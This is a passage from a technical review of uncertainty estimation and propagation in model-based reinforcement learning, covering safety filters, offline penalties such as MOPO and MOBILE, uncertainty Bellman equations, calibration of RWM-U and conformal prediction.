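The learned policy also kept closer to the centre of the track. Unlike the existing controller, it took fast corners by letting the wheel slip in a controlled way. This slip is hard to reproduce in a purely physics-based simulation.

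This result shows that a policy can learn a difficult task on hardware when most of its training data come from Infoprop rollouts. It is weak evidence that Infoprop caused the success, because Subhasish and colleagues describe a single training run and did not run MBPO or MACURA on the robot. The reference speeds come from a controller that was not designed for racing. The paper doesn't report how long the rollouts were or how often the stopping rules ended them.

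### A learned safety filter

Two further papers from the institute use Infoprop's uncertainty estimates to prevent accidents during training. One, by Eisele and colleagues, introduces Dyna-SAuR (Dyna-style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning), which learns a filter that separates allowed from forbidden actions in every state. If the policy proposes a forbidden action, the robot carries out the nearest allowed one instead.

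The filter trains only on Infoprop rollouts. It receives a reward of 1 for each step on which the state is safe and the model passes the one-step entropy test. If either condition fails, it receives −100 and the rollout ends. The penalty is as large as the total discounted reward for staying safe forever, given the discount factor of 0.99. A second term in the filter's objective favours forbidding few actions. The control policy then learns with the filter active and collects 40,000 real transitions, after which the model, filter and policy train again. As the model improves, the region that passes the test grows, and the filter can allow more actions.

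Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR with ten seeds on two simulated tasks. In a version of cart-pole, the cart had to reach a goal at 4.1 on a track that ended at 4.8, without letting the pole tilt more than 0.42 radians (24 degrees). In a version of Walker2d, the robot had to walk without falling or jumping too high. They compared Dyna-SAuR with PPO-Lagrangian, which limits the average number of failures; DH-RL, which learns a similar filter by trial and error in the real environment; and Infoprop-Dyna, which has no protection against failures.

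Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures than any other method, with at most one per seed on cart-pole. Its returns were the highest of the three safe methods on cart-pole and matched PPO-Lagrangian's on Walker2d. Infoprop-Dyna had higher returns than Dyna-SAuR on both tasks but failed far more often.

The failure counts exclude the initial data that Dyna-SAuR needs to build its filter. Eisele and colleagues collected these data without safety constraints, using 30,000 steps on cart-pole and 4 million on Walker2d, and gave the other methods the same number of steps before the count began. Four million steps is a lot for a model-based method, and more than model-free SAC used on Ant. The filter needs this much data because uncertainty must be low across half of a six-dimensional action space at once, which requires dense coverage. The data can come from old logs or another controller,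 so the approach suits a robot that already has a safe way of moving and needs a better one.

On Walker2d, Infoprop performed well from the start but then barely improved. Eisele and colleagues take this as a sign that the trusted region grows too slowly when there are many state variables.

The paper also says that its Infoprop-Dyna baseline used Infoprop's standard settings, apart from less frequent retraining, but its table of settings gives a factor of 1 for the accumulated limit instead of 100. With a factor of 1, a whole rollout could lose only as much information as one exceptionally good step loses. At most about 1% of rollouts from familiar states would get past their first step, so the agent would learn almost entirely from real data. The 1 may be a misprint, but if it is correct, the baseline's returns are weak evidence of how well Infoprop's long rollouts work.

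Eisele and colleagues also did not run the filter without the entropy test. Their ablations removed the new way of describing the boundary, the preference for permissive filters and the choice of starting states, and all three mattered. So the evidence that the entropy test makes the filter safer comes mostly from a check of one-step errors on cart-pole, where every prediction that passed the test was accurate.

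### A predictive safety filter

The second method, Frauenknecht and colleagues' UPSi (Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filter), plans ahead at every step instead of learning a filter in advance. It searches for a sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the one the policy proposed. The region the robot could reach along this sequence must avoid all forbidden states, stay where the model is certain, and end in a set of states from which the robot can be kept safe.

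UPSi takes the fused distribution and the gain K from Infoprop, but not the sampled rollouts or the entropy. It propagates the region by linearising the model at each step, so it is closer to the analytic methods.

Frauenknecht and colleagues checked the predicted region by simulating a cart-pole 100,000 times, and every trajectory stayed inside it at every step. They assumed that they knew the size of the largest possible noise and how quickly the dynamics change from state to state, and that the model was accurate in the region. The experiment therefore supports the calculation, but it doesn't show whether an ensemble's own errors would invalidate it.

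In practice these constants are usually unknown. For the learning experiments, Frauenknecht and colleagues used a simpler version that treats the uncertainty as a Gaussian and cuts it off at a chosen probability. It also ignores how certainty varies within the region and leaves out the feedback controller that would keep the region small. They acknowledge that these simplifications break the formal guarantees.

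The simplified filter was built into MBPO and tested with eight seeds on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a drone with 12 state variables. Returns were about as high as for plain MBPO and SAC. UPSi had fewer failures than XMPSC, an earlier predictive filter that also uses a probabilistic ensemble but doesn't require the model's predictions to be certain. The difference was larger on the cart-pole and the drone than on the pendulum. The paper gives the failure counts only as curves.

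Frauenknecht and colleagues think the certainty requirement is the likely reason, since more state variables give a planner more ways to exploit model errors. UPSi also found a valid plan more often than XMPSC and changed the policy's action more often, which would itself reduce failures. The search for a plan converges slowly, and they say it must be faster before UPSi can be used on real robots.

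### Independent evidence

As of December 2026, no group outside RWTH Aachen appears to have published a test of Infoprop or a detailed criticism of it. Every result above for Infoprop or its uncertainty estimates comes from the institute that developed the method. The code for Infoprop-Dyna, Dyna-SAuR and UPSi is public, so other groups could repeat the simulated experiments.

*Biased Dreams*, which shares two authors with the Infoprop paper, is the closest thing to an outside comparison. It compares rollouts from Infoprop's ensemble with those from two latent-state models, starting from points inside and outside the training data. In their 2026 overview, Frauenknecht and colleagues write that uncertainty in latent-state models behaves fundamentally differently from uncertainty in models of physical states, and they leave adapting Infoprop to latent-state models for future work. Infoprop's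 published successes therefore all involve robots whose state is known or estimated from sensors, and none involves learning from camera images.

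## Carrying uncertainty into returns and values

An agent chooses actions by their expected return, so uncertainty about a state matters only through its effect on the rewards that may follow. Ten centimetres of uncertainty about a robot's position matters a great deal at the top of a staircase but not at all in the middle of a room. Accounting for this effect is most pressing in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed dataset.

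### A penalty on every uncertain step

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020) subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain. The size of the penalty comes from an exact formula for the error in a model's estimate of a policy's return.

Let V(s) be the value of state s in the real environment. Imagine a trajectory that follows the model for t steps and the real environment after that. Letting the model handle one more step changes a single transition, and the expected return changes by γ^(t+1) times the average of

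G(s, a) = average V of the model's next states − average V of the real next states

Adding up these changes turns a fully real trajectory into a fully imagined one, so

model return − real return = γ × average of [ G(0) + γ G(1) + γ² G(2) + … ]

where G(t) is the value of G at step t of a rollout in the model.

Nobody knows V, so Yu and colleagues replace G with an upper bound, c × u(s, a). Here u(s, a) is at least as large as the distance between the model's next-state distribution and the real one, and c depends on the choice of distance:

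- With the Wasserstein distance, c is the Lipschitz constant of V.
- With the total variation distance, c is r_max/(1 − γ), the highest value a state can have if rewards lie between 0 and r_max.

The agent then trains in the model with the reward

r(s, a) − λ u(s, a), with λ = γc

A policy's return under this reward is never higher than its real return. Yu and colleagues also prove that the learned policy's real return is at least any other policy's real return minus 2λ times the total u that the other policy collects in the model. The policy that gathered the data mostly stays where the model is accurate, so the learned policy shouldn't be much worse.

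MOPO penalizes each step using only the one-step uncertainty at the state the rollout has reached. It doesn't propagate a distribution over states, so λ has to account for the later effects of each error. Suppose the reward in the random walk is the current position and γ = 0.99. An error of 0.005 shifts every later reward by 0.005, so the Lipschitz constant of V is 100 and λ is 99. The penalty is 99 × 0.005 = 0.495 per step, which adds up to 49.5 after discounting. This is exactly how much a member with a drift of 0.005 overestimates the return.

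Yu and colleagues prefer the total variation distance because it requires only that rewards be bounded, but the resulting penalty is far too large. The distance between that member and the real system is 0.20, so the penalty would be nearly 20 times the largest possible reward at every step.

In practice they tune λ by hand and set u to the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicts, a choice they acknowledge has no theoretical guarantee. This u measures predicted noise and ignores disagreement between members. In the random walk, every member predicts a standard deviation of 0.01, so the penalty would be the same whether their drifts differed by 0.005 or by 5.

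MOPO nevertheless did well on tasks that required going beyond the recorded data. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a half-cheetah learning to run and changed the reward so that it also had to jump. MOPO's average return was 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded episode and 2,971 for MBPO, which has no penalty. They point out that a penalty, unlike a stopping rule, lets the agent take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. Li and colleagues later combined this kind of penalty with PPO, a model-free algorithm, to train their robots, while NEUBAY uses no penalty and relies on long rollouts.

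### How errors add up over a return

Adding penalties along a rollout amounts to adding standard deviations, which is correct only if all the errors shift the return in the same direction. Suppose the reward in the random walk is now the distance moved to the right. Without discounting, the return over 100 steps is the net distance moved to the right. The model's error in each reward has a standard deviation of 0.005, and the uncertainty of the return depends on how the errors at different steps are correlated.

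| Errors at different steps | Calculation | Standard deviation of the return |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: add the variances | √100 × 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Shared within each stretch of 20 steps | √5 × 20 × 0.005 | 0.22 |
| The same throughout: add the standard deviations | 100 × 0.005 | 0.50 |

The middle row could describe a floor with five different surfaces and one unknown model error on each. Handling this case correctly requires tracking the covariances between steps, as Hewing and colleagues do for states.

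Overstating the total uncertainty can also mislead an agent that explores by seeking out uncertainty. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue et al., 2017) gives the example of a choice between two actions. One leads to a single uncertain reward, and the other to a chain of ten independent rewards whose sum is equally uncertain. If the agent adds standard deviations, the chain looks √10 ≈ 3.2 times as uncertain as it is. The agent then has to try the chain ten times as often as the single reward before the two look equally uncertain, even if the single reward is better.

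### Passing variance through the Bellman equation

In the Bellman equation, the value of a state, V(s), equals the reward plus γ times the average value of the next state, V(s′). Daniel Schneegass, Alexander Hans and Steffen Udluft were among the first to carry uncertainty through this equation, in work published around 2010. According to *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023), that work used standard statistical error propagation and assumed that the values have a Gaussian distribution.

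O'Donoghue and colleagues make no such assumption. Their uncertainty Bellman equation has the same form as the ordinary one:

U(s) = u(s) + γ² × average of U(s′)

Here u(s) is the local uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the reward and the transition probabilities at s. The discount factor is squared because U is a variance. An agent can learn U with the same methods it uses to learn values. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that U is at least as large as the variance of the value for a fixed policy if there are finitely many states, the rewards are bounded, and the agent never visits a state twice in an episode.

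The equation adds variances, so the errors at different steps must be independent. The agent therefore must not return to a state, because it would meet the same error again. Luis and colleagues also assume that the agent's uncertainty about one state is unrelated to its uncertainty about another.

Both papers treat the assumption that states are never revisited as harmless, because adding the time step to the state makes every visit a new state. But this turns one unknown quantity into many, and under the second assumption the floor at step 5 and the same floor at step 50 are then unrelated. For the random walk with a constant drift, the equation would give a standard deviation of 0.05 when the correct one is 0.50. PILCO and TS1 make the same mistake with states.

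O'Donoghue and colleagues replaced the random exploration of the DQN algorithm with exploration guided by a learned U and tested it on 57 Atari games. Scores improved on 51 games, and the median score rose from 79% to 95% of a human expert's. A version that passed uncertainty back over 150 steps at a time reached 126%. Several conditions of the proof don't hold in these games, because the agent can return to a state, its policy keeps changing, and it only approximates the local uncertainty. The results therefore show that U is useful for guiding exploration, but they don't establish that it is an accurate variance.

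### What the exact equation corrected

O'Donoghue and colleagues' U is only an upper bound, as is the tighter version that Zhou and colleagues published in 2020. Luis and colleagues found and removed the remaining error in the tighter version.

The older equations overestimate the variance of a state's value when the next state is random. Suppose a state leads to A or B with equal probability, and the agent's estimates of their values have independent errors, each with a variance of 25. The value of the first state is the average of the two, so its variance is (25 + 25)/4 = 12.5, because the errors partly cancel. The older equations average the two variances and get 25.

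Luis and colleagues correct this with a different local uncertainty:

u(s) = γ² × [ variance of the mean value of s′ − average variance of the value of s′ ]

The first term uses the average model and the average value of each next state. The second term is the average of the variances computed in each plausible environment with that environment's own values. In the example, u is −12.5 and U is −12.5 + 25 = 12.5, which is the correct value. The local uncertainty u is negative because it accounts for the cancellation.

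In the paper's small example with four equally likely environments, the older equation gives a variance of 21.3 and the correct equation gives 15.7. The two equations agree if both the environment and the policy are deterministic. In two grid worlds that require long exploration, the agent using the exact variance lost the least reward while learning, although one of the worlds contains loops and so violates the assumptions.

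The correction was harder to use with neural networks. In a longer version, *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023), Luis and colleagues report that the local uncertainty was often around 0.001, too small for a network to learn from. Their agent, QU-SAC, therefore trains a separate critic on each ensemble member's rollouts and uses the variance of the critics' values as u instead.

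This variance already covers the whole future, including errors that persist, because each critic learns the return in one fixed environment. The equation then adds it up again at every step. If the variance were the same everywhere, U would be about 49 times as large as the variance with γ = 0.99, and its square root would be about 7 times the standard deviation. QU-SAC therefore produces a useful warning signal, but not the exact variance derived in the theory.

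QU-SAC adds a multiple of √U to the value to encourage exploration and subtracts one when it learns offline. On the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, it scored 70.2 on average, compared with 66.8 for Luis and colleagues' own implementation of MOPO and 79.3 for CBOP, the best method in their comparison. They also list published MOPO results that average 49.4. The two sets of MOPO results differ by 17.4 points, while QU-SAC beat their MOPO by only 3.4, so small gaps on this benchmark are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

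### Penalising what matters to the value

MOPO penalises uncertainty about the next state whether or not it affects the return. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such penalties are loose bounds on the uncertainty that matters. Their method, MOBILE, measures uncertainty in the Bellman target, the number that the critic trains towards:

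target = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

MOBILE draws several next states from the ensemble, computes a Bellman target for each, and uses the spread of the targets as the penalty. Suppose a walking robot's value falls by 50 for every radian of tilt and doesn't depend on its position. An uncertainty of 0.1 radians in the tilt then gives a spread of about 5, while uncertainty in the position adds nothing. Sun and colleagues report that their measure can be much closer to the true error of the Bellman target than earlier measures, and that MOBILE did better than earlier offline methods on most D4RL and NeoRL tasks.

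The penalty depends on the learned Q, so it can miss dangers that Q doesn't reflect. If Q is wrongly flat around a cliff edge, next states on both sides of the edge give the same target, and the penalty is zero.

The spread also comes from a small sample, typically ten next states. Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir (2024), in *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the resulting randomness slows learning. Their method, MOMBO, replaces the sampling with moment matching, which PILCO applies to states, and carries a Gaussian through the critic layer by layer:

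1. A layer's weighted sum with weights w turns input means μ and variances σ² into a mean of Σ wμ and a variance of Σ w²σ².
2. The activation function max(0, x) cuts off the negative part. The mean and variance of the result have closed forms. For an input with mean 0 and variance 1, they are 0.40 and 0.34.
3. The method treats the result as a Gaussian again and passes it to the next layer.

The output is a mean and a standard deviation for the value of the next state, and the critic trains towards

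r + γ × mean − βγ × standard deviation

where β sets the degree of caution. The whole calculation takes about as long as two ordinary passes through the network.

In an illustration, MOMBO gave a much smaller variance than 10,000 random samples did. This is more likely an underestimate than the greater precision Akgül and colleagues present it as, because 10,000 samples determine a standard deviation to within about 1%. One possible cause is that MOMBO ignores correlations between units in the same layer. Suppose one unit computes max(0, x) and another max(0, −x), for a standard normal x. Their difference has variance 1 and their sum has variance 0.36, but MOMBO gives 0.68 for both, so ignoring correlations can make the variance too small or too large.

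On the 12 D4RL datasets, with four runs each, the averages were:

| | MOPO | MOBILE | MOMBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 67.6 | 79.8 | 79.5 |
| Average score during training | 57.5 | 67.7 | 70.5 |
| How often the penalty covered the error | 6% | 33% | 41% |

MOMBO learned somewhat faster than MOBILE but ended at the same level. The last row gives the share of state-action pairs where the penalty was at least as large as the actual error in the Bellman target, averaged over Akgül and colleagues' figures for the individual datasets. The theory behind all three methods requires this for every pair, and even the best penalty falls well short. The penalty in MOPO covers the error for only one pair in 17, so MOPO's performance can't come from the bound that motivated it.

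Researchers tuned the penalty weights for D4RL by trial and error, so Akgül and colleagues also compared the methods with one shared weight. They used datasets in which 1% of the data came from a trained policy and the rest from a random one. MOMBO scored 37.0, MOBILE 32.4 and MOPO 27.9.

*VIPO* (2026) uses inconsistencies in the value estimates as an additional training signal for the dynamics model. This replaces rule-of-thumb uncertainty estimates, which the paper describes as unreliable.

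### Weighting rollouts of different lengths

An agent can also choose how much of a rollout to use based on its uncertainty about returns, since a longer rollout reduces the effect of errors in Q but adds errors from the model. Earlier value-expansion methods used a fixed number of steps chosen by hand, ten on half-cheetah and three on Walker2d.

Buckman, Hafner and colleagues (2018), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion*, avoid choosing a single rollout length by combining all lengths. Their method, STEVE, has four dynamics models, four reward models and four value networks, which combine to give 64 versions of the target for each length. STEVE averages the versions for each length and weights each average by the inverse of the versions' variance. For example, if the variances for zero, one and two steps are 4, 1 and 2, the weights are 14%,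 57% and 29%.

These weights minimise the expected squared error of the combined target if the targets for different rollout lengths are independent and unbiased. The method assumes independence even though the targets share models and rewards, and it assumes zero bias because Buckman and colleagues found no reliable way to estimate it. If all four value networks overrate a state by the same amount, the wrong target gets a large weight because they agree.

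In a small test on a chain of 100 states, the methods used a model that predicted a random next state 10% of the time. Fixed-length value expansion diverged, whereas STEVE found the correct values about twice as fast as learning without a model. On simulated robots, STEVE matched or beat both fixed-length value expansion and DDPG, a model-free algorithm, on every task. Among these methods, only STEVE learned much on the hardest tasks, such as Humanoid, within 5 million steps.

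On Humanoid, averaging all rollout lengths equally led to fast learning at first, but performance soon fell behind DDPG's. A version of STEVE that included the covariances between targets had the same problem, although its calculation should be more accurate. Each variant ran only twice, so the comparison is weak evidence against tracking covariances.

On most tasks, STEVE gave about half the weight to targets that used the model. But on Humanoid it stopped using the model almost immediately, so better use of rollouts can't fully explain its large advantage there. Buckman and colleagues later found signs that STEVE also reduces overestimation of action values, which may partly explain that advantage.

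### Critic disagreement and distant rewards

*ELVIS* applies a similar idea to camera images. The agent plans in the latent space of an RSSM and has an ensemble of critics. It computes the return of a rollout backwards from the last step:

G(t) = r(t) + γ × [ (1 − λ(t)) × mean critic value of the next state + λ(t) × G(t+1) ]

In this formula, λ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to MOPO's penalty weight. If λ(t) is 0.9 throughout, the reward ten steps later counts for 35% of its usual discounted weight, and if it is 0.5, for 0.1%. ELVIS lowers λ(t) when the critics' mean value plus β times their standard deviation is high, which replaces the distant rewards with the critics' estimate.

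The rule uses both the mean value and the uncertainty to set how far ahead the agent looks. With β = 1, a state with a value of 100 and a spread of 1 shortens the horizon more than one with a value of 50 and a spread of 10, even though the critics agree much more closely about the first. The paper's reasoning is that a rollout can stop once it reaches a promising state but should continue if it hasn't found one. As a result, the agent also trusts long rollouts through uncertain states if their value is low.

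In ELVIS, the critics' spread is also a weak indicator of errors in the dynamics model, because all critics train towards the same return from the same RSSM. If the RSSM is wrong, they can all learn the same wrong value. In QU-SAC, each critic learns from a different model.

On 14 simulated control tasks with five seeds each, planning 15 steps ahead worked much better than planning 5, and fixing λ greatly reduced performance. Adjusting the weight of distant rewards therefore helped, but the experiment doesn't separate the gain from the critics' spread from the gain from their mean.

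The agent also learned in simulation to spray sand evenly onto a surface, then did so on a real robot without further training, while dust hid parts of the scene. Over five trials, average roughness was 2.2 mm, compared with 9.3 mm for DreamerV3, which doesn't plan while acting, and 16.3 mm for TD-MPC2, which plans but has no long-term memory. The three agents differ in several ways, and the hardware test did not include ELVIS with a fixed λ, so the results are stronger evidence for the complete agent than for its use of uncertainty.

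## Do uncertainty estimates stay calibrated as the horizon grows?

A reward penalty works if the uncertainty estimate is larger where the model is worse. A controller that keeps a robot away from a wall needs an accurate estimate of how far off the predicted position could be, both one step and 100 steps ahead. An estimate that is good enough for the penalty can therefore be useless for the controller.

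### How researchers score uncertainty estimates

Four measures are common:

- **Coverage** is the share of true outcomes inside a stated interval. The one-sigma interval reaches from one predicted standard deviation below the predicted mean to one above it. For a calibrated Gaussian forecast it contains the truth 68% of the time, and the two-sigma interval does so 95% of the time.
- **The error-to-spread ratio** is the average absolute error divided by the average predicted standard deviation. A calibrated Gaussian forecast has a ratio of 0.80, because a Gaussian variable is on average 0.80 standard deviations from its mean. A higher ratio means that the forecast is overconfident.
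- **The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS)** compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome. It is the average distance between a forecast sample and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two forecast samples. Lower is better.
- **Spearman's rank correlation** compares the order of the predicted uncertainties with the order of the actual errors. It is 1 if the more uncertain prediction always has the larger error, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

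A narrow forecast gets a better CRPS than a wide one only when the outcome falls close to its centre. A Gaussian forecast with a standard deviation of 1 scores 0.23 if the outcome is at its centre and 0.60 if the outcome is 1 away, where lower is better. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the scores are 0.02 and 0.94.

Rank correlation ignores the size of the predicted uncertainties. If every predicted standard deviation is a tenth of what it should be, the order of the predictions doesn't change, but one-sigma coverage falls to 8%. Rank correlations along a rollout also tend to look good because errors usually grow with time, so even a count of the steps so far correlates with the errors.

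### Coverage in the random walk

The coverage of an ensemble forecast depends on how the members' predictions are spread around the truth, which nobody knows in practice. In the random walk, if the members' drifts scatter at random around the true drift, the centre of the forecast is typically 0.22 from the true mean after 100 steps. With the noise added, the real state is typically 0.24 from the centre.

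The true drift might instead be another draw from the distribution that produced the members' drifts. This is the usual Bayesian reading of an ensemble, in which the members and the real system are equally plausible candidates. The typical distance is then 0.56, because the members scatter around a value that differs from the true drift.

The table shows one-sigma coverage at step 100 under both assumptions, using the spreads worked out earlier.

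| Scheme | Spread at step 100 | Members scatter around the truth | Truth is one more draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infoprop | 0.10 | 32% | 14% |
| TS1 | 0.11 | 35% | 16% |
| TS-infinity | 0.51 | 96% | 64% |

TS-infinity comes close to 68% under the Bayesian reading, but its uncertainty estimates are much too large if the members' errors are centred on the truth. With each forecast treated as a Gaussian, TS-infinity has a CRPS of 0.31 under the Bayesian reading, better than the 0.39 of the other two. If the errors are centred on the truth, all three score between 0.15 and 0.16, and TS-infinity is slightly the worst.

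A one-step test would reveal none of this. At the first step, coverage is between 62% and 72% for every scheme under either assumption.

Frauenknecht and colleagues designed Infoprop's spread to match the environment's own randomness, not to serve as an interval for the real state, so its low coverage is not a fault.

### Ranking errors and sizing them

Offline methods such as MOPO subtract an uncertainty penalty from the reward. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) compared six proposed formulas for this penalty by how well they tracked the model's true error. It reported rank correlation separately from Pearson correlation, which is 1 only if the penalty rises linearly with the error.

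The harder of their two tests used states that an agent reaches when it exploits the model. They trained policies in the model without a penalty and picked the five whose returns the model most overestimated. They then loaded every imagined state and action into the real simulator and compared the simulator's next state with the model's.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah: rank | HalfCheetah: Pearson | Hopper: rank | Hopper: Pearson |
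|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of all members' predictions combined | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Largest gap between two members' means | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Divergence of one member from the rest (M2AC) | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The first three penalties rank errors about equally well, but all three are worse at matching the errors' size. M2AC's score hardly works here, though Lu and colleagues point out that its designers meant it for agents that learn online from much less data. On HalfCheetah, the best penalty's rank correlation was 0.82 on recorded data from other policies but considerably lower on the exploited states, where an offline agent needs the penalty most.

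Errors in these rollouts came in spikes, from which the model often recovered, rather than simply building up. The combined standard deviation was a good indicator of the spikes. It was higher for a step in the worst 10% than for one of the other steps 90% of the time. It was a weaker indicator of states far from the data (79%), partly because the model was sometimes accurate there.

The size of the penalty also seemed to affect the learned policies. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the two penalties rank errors almost identically. But on Hopper the variance never led to high returns, and on HalfCheetah it gave significantly better results than the standard deviation. These runs came from an automated search that changed several settings at once, so other settings may explain some of the difference. Size could still matter because the penalty is weighed against the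 reward at every step, and squaring it makes large uncertainties count for much more than small ones.

### Disagreement on a four-legged robot

RWM-U, the recurrent model whose five output heads share one network, penalises the reward by the heads' disagreement during 100-step rollouts. *Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025), the first version of the RWM-U paper, plots the disagreement next to the prediction error and describes the correlation as strong, but gives no coefficient. Singh's *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* measures the correlation on the model checkpoint that Li, Krause and Hutter released.

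Singh used the same ten episodes as in the comparison of training methods and took two non-overlapping stretches of 400 steps from each, which makes 20 independent trajectories. The model reads the first 32 steps of a stretch and predicts the other 368 from its own output. Singh counted a prediction of a single state variable as covered if its error was at most one standard deviation of the heads' means.

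The disagreement ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps. It beat a plain step counter at every horizon from 8 steps on, and it still correlated with the error (0.42) when Singh held the trajectory and step number fixed. In a test on 70 shorter stretches, it also beat another readily available signal, the size of the model's predicted change in the state.

As a measure of size, it failed. Each figure below averages over all steps up to the given horizon.

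| Steps ahead | 1 | 100 | 368 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-to-spread ratio (calibrated: 0.80) | 8.3 | 33 | 34 |
| One-sigma coverage (calibrated: 68%) | 16% | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| Factor that would restore 68% coverage | 6.6 | 31 | 42 |

If the spread were always 6.6 times too small, multiplying the penalty weight by 6.6 would give the same penalty as a calibrated estimate. But the factor grows from 6.6 to 31 over the rollouts on which the policy trains, so no single weight can correct it.

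### Why the spread was too small

Singh found three causes. One is that the released evaluation code feeds the average of the five heads back into the model, so their disagreement reflects only the latest step. In the random walk, this would give one-sigma coverage of about 2% at step 100, even if the members scattered around the truth.

When Singh rolled out each head from its own predictions, as in TS-infinity, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%, and the gap between spread and error shrank by about three quarters on a logarithmic scale.

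Another cause is the shared network, which accounts for 89% of each ensemble member's parameters. Singh trained five fully separate models on eight of the episodes and tested them on the other two. At 100 steps, their error-to-spread ratio was half that of models with a shared network, and coverage reached 60% when each member followed its own predictions. The test had only four independent trajectories, and the separate models also have 3.5 times as many parameters, so sharing may not explain the whole difference.

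The last cause is already present at the first step, before error accumulates. There, the separate models' squared error was 2.6 times what their disagreement implied, compared with 174 times for the released checkpoint. Some one-step error probably comes from limits that all members share, so their disagreement does not reflect it.

Singh also found a separate fault, in the noise that each head predicts for itself. A head outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, draws a random sample from that Gaussian, and trains on the squared distance between the sample and the true value y. The average of this loss over many samples is

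(μ − y)² + σ²

which is smallest when σ is zero, whatever the data. The negative log-likelihood that PETS uses doesn't have this flaw. On artificial data with known noise, the released loss gave a σ 22 times too small, and the likelihood loss recovered the right level. In the released checkpoint, the heads' own σ was 1,827 times smaller than the one-step error.

This collapse does not enter the reward penalty, which uses only the disagreement. But because of the collapse, RWM-U's low estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is not evidence that the robot has little process noise.

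Singh worked alone and tested one simulated robot with one gait on flat ground. Nobody outside Li and colleagues' group knows which data the released checkpoint trained on, so it may have seen the test episodes. In Singh's own models, testing on training episodes made the 100-step ratio look about a third better than it was. Singh also did not test the rollouts that the released code uses for policy training, in which each imagined robot follows a single head. But the finding about the loss follows from the formula, so it would apply to any model trained this way.

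### Recalibrating a one-step model

The simplest repair leaves the model alone and corrects its stated probabilities. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add this step to any agent that learns a probabilistic model:

1. Hold back part of the recorded transitions as a calibration set.
2. For each held-back transition, compute the probability F that the model gave to a next state at or below the one that occurred.
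3. For every probability p, count how often F was at most p. A calibrated model gives p itself.
4. Fit a curve R that maps each stated probability to the observed frequency, and apply R to all later predictions.

Suppose the model's standard deviation is half the true value. The model predicts that 84% of outcomes will lie below one of its standard deviations above its mean, but only 69% do, so R maps 0.84 to 0.69. The corrected 84% point is two of the model's standard deviations above its mean, which equals one true standard deviation.

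Useful predictions must be sharp, meaning as narrow as the data allow, as well as calibrated. A model that predicts the same long-run average distribution in every state is calibrated, but its predictions don't distinguish good actions from bad ones. Malik and colleagues prove that a calibrated model gives the correct value for a policy, but the proof concerns the average over the states that the policy visits in the long run. Even the uninformative model above meets the theorem's condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee good planning.

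Their experiments are better evidence. For a supermarket chain, recalibrating a planner's demand model cut the units that spoiled or ran out from 20,506 to 16,793. The uncalibrated planner wasted less food (3,148 units against 7,466) but ran out of stock far more often, because its demand forecasts were overconfident. On three simulated control tasks, they recalibrated the ensemble in PETS after every trial, using distribution sampling. The agent learned at least as fast as it did without recalibration on all three. On HalfCheetah, it needed half as much data as the previous best method.

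However, the curve R corrects one step at a time. In the random walk, one-step coverage is already close to 68%, so R would change almost nothing, and coverage at step 100 would stay as low as in the table. When errors repeat along a rollout, the correction has to be fitted at the horizon where the forecast will be used.

### One multiplier per horizon

Singh tried this on RWM-U, with a separate multiplier for the spread at each horizon. Singh fitted the multipliers on nine episodes and tested them on the tenth, rotating the held-out episode. They brought one-sigma coverage to within ten percentage points of 68% at all six horizons tested, and the CRPS at 100 steps improved from 0.66 to 0.58.

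The two-sigma intervals still had only 84% coverage at 100 steps, instead of 95%. The errors have heavy tails, so very large errors occur more often than they would under a Gaussian with the right one-sigma width. A multiplier can't correct this because it widens the distribution without changing its shape. For a robot near a wall, these rare large errors matter most because they can lead to a collision.

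These figures may also be too good, because the checkpoint could have trained on the same episodes. On models that Singh trained, with test episodes excluded from training, the multipliers were unreliable. In the larger test, a multiplier restored coverage to within ten percentage points of the target in 72 of 180 combinations of model, test episode and horizon. Average coverage at 100 steps was 67%, close to the target, because intervals that were too wide on some episodes offset intervals that were too narrow on others. An engineer with one robot in one situation therefore can't rely on the average.

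### Intervals with a guarantee

Conformal prediction turns this kind of rescaling into a method with a proof. It needs a set of n calibration trajectories that the model did not train on:

1. Compute a score for each trajectory, such as the error at step 100 divided by the predicted standard deviation.
2. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1) × target coverage, rounded up.
3. Multiply the predicted standard deviation of a new rollout by this score to get the half-width of the interval.

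The interval then contains the truth at least as often as the target requires, and at most 1/(n + 1) more often if no two scores are equal. This holds even if the errors aren't Gaussian or the model is poor, though a poor model gives wide intervals. With nine trajectories and a target of 68%, the method takes the seventh smallest score and reaches 70%. A target of 95% would require the tenth smallest of nine scores, so a finite interval at that level needs at least 19 trajectories.

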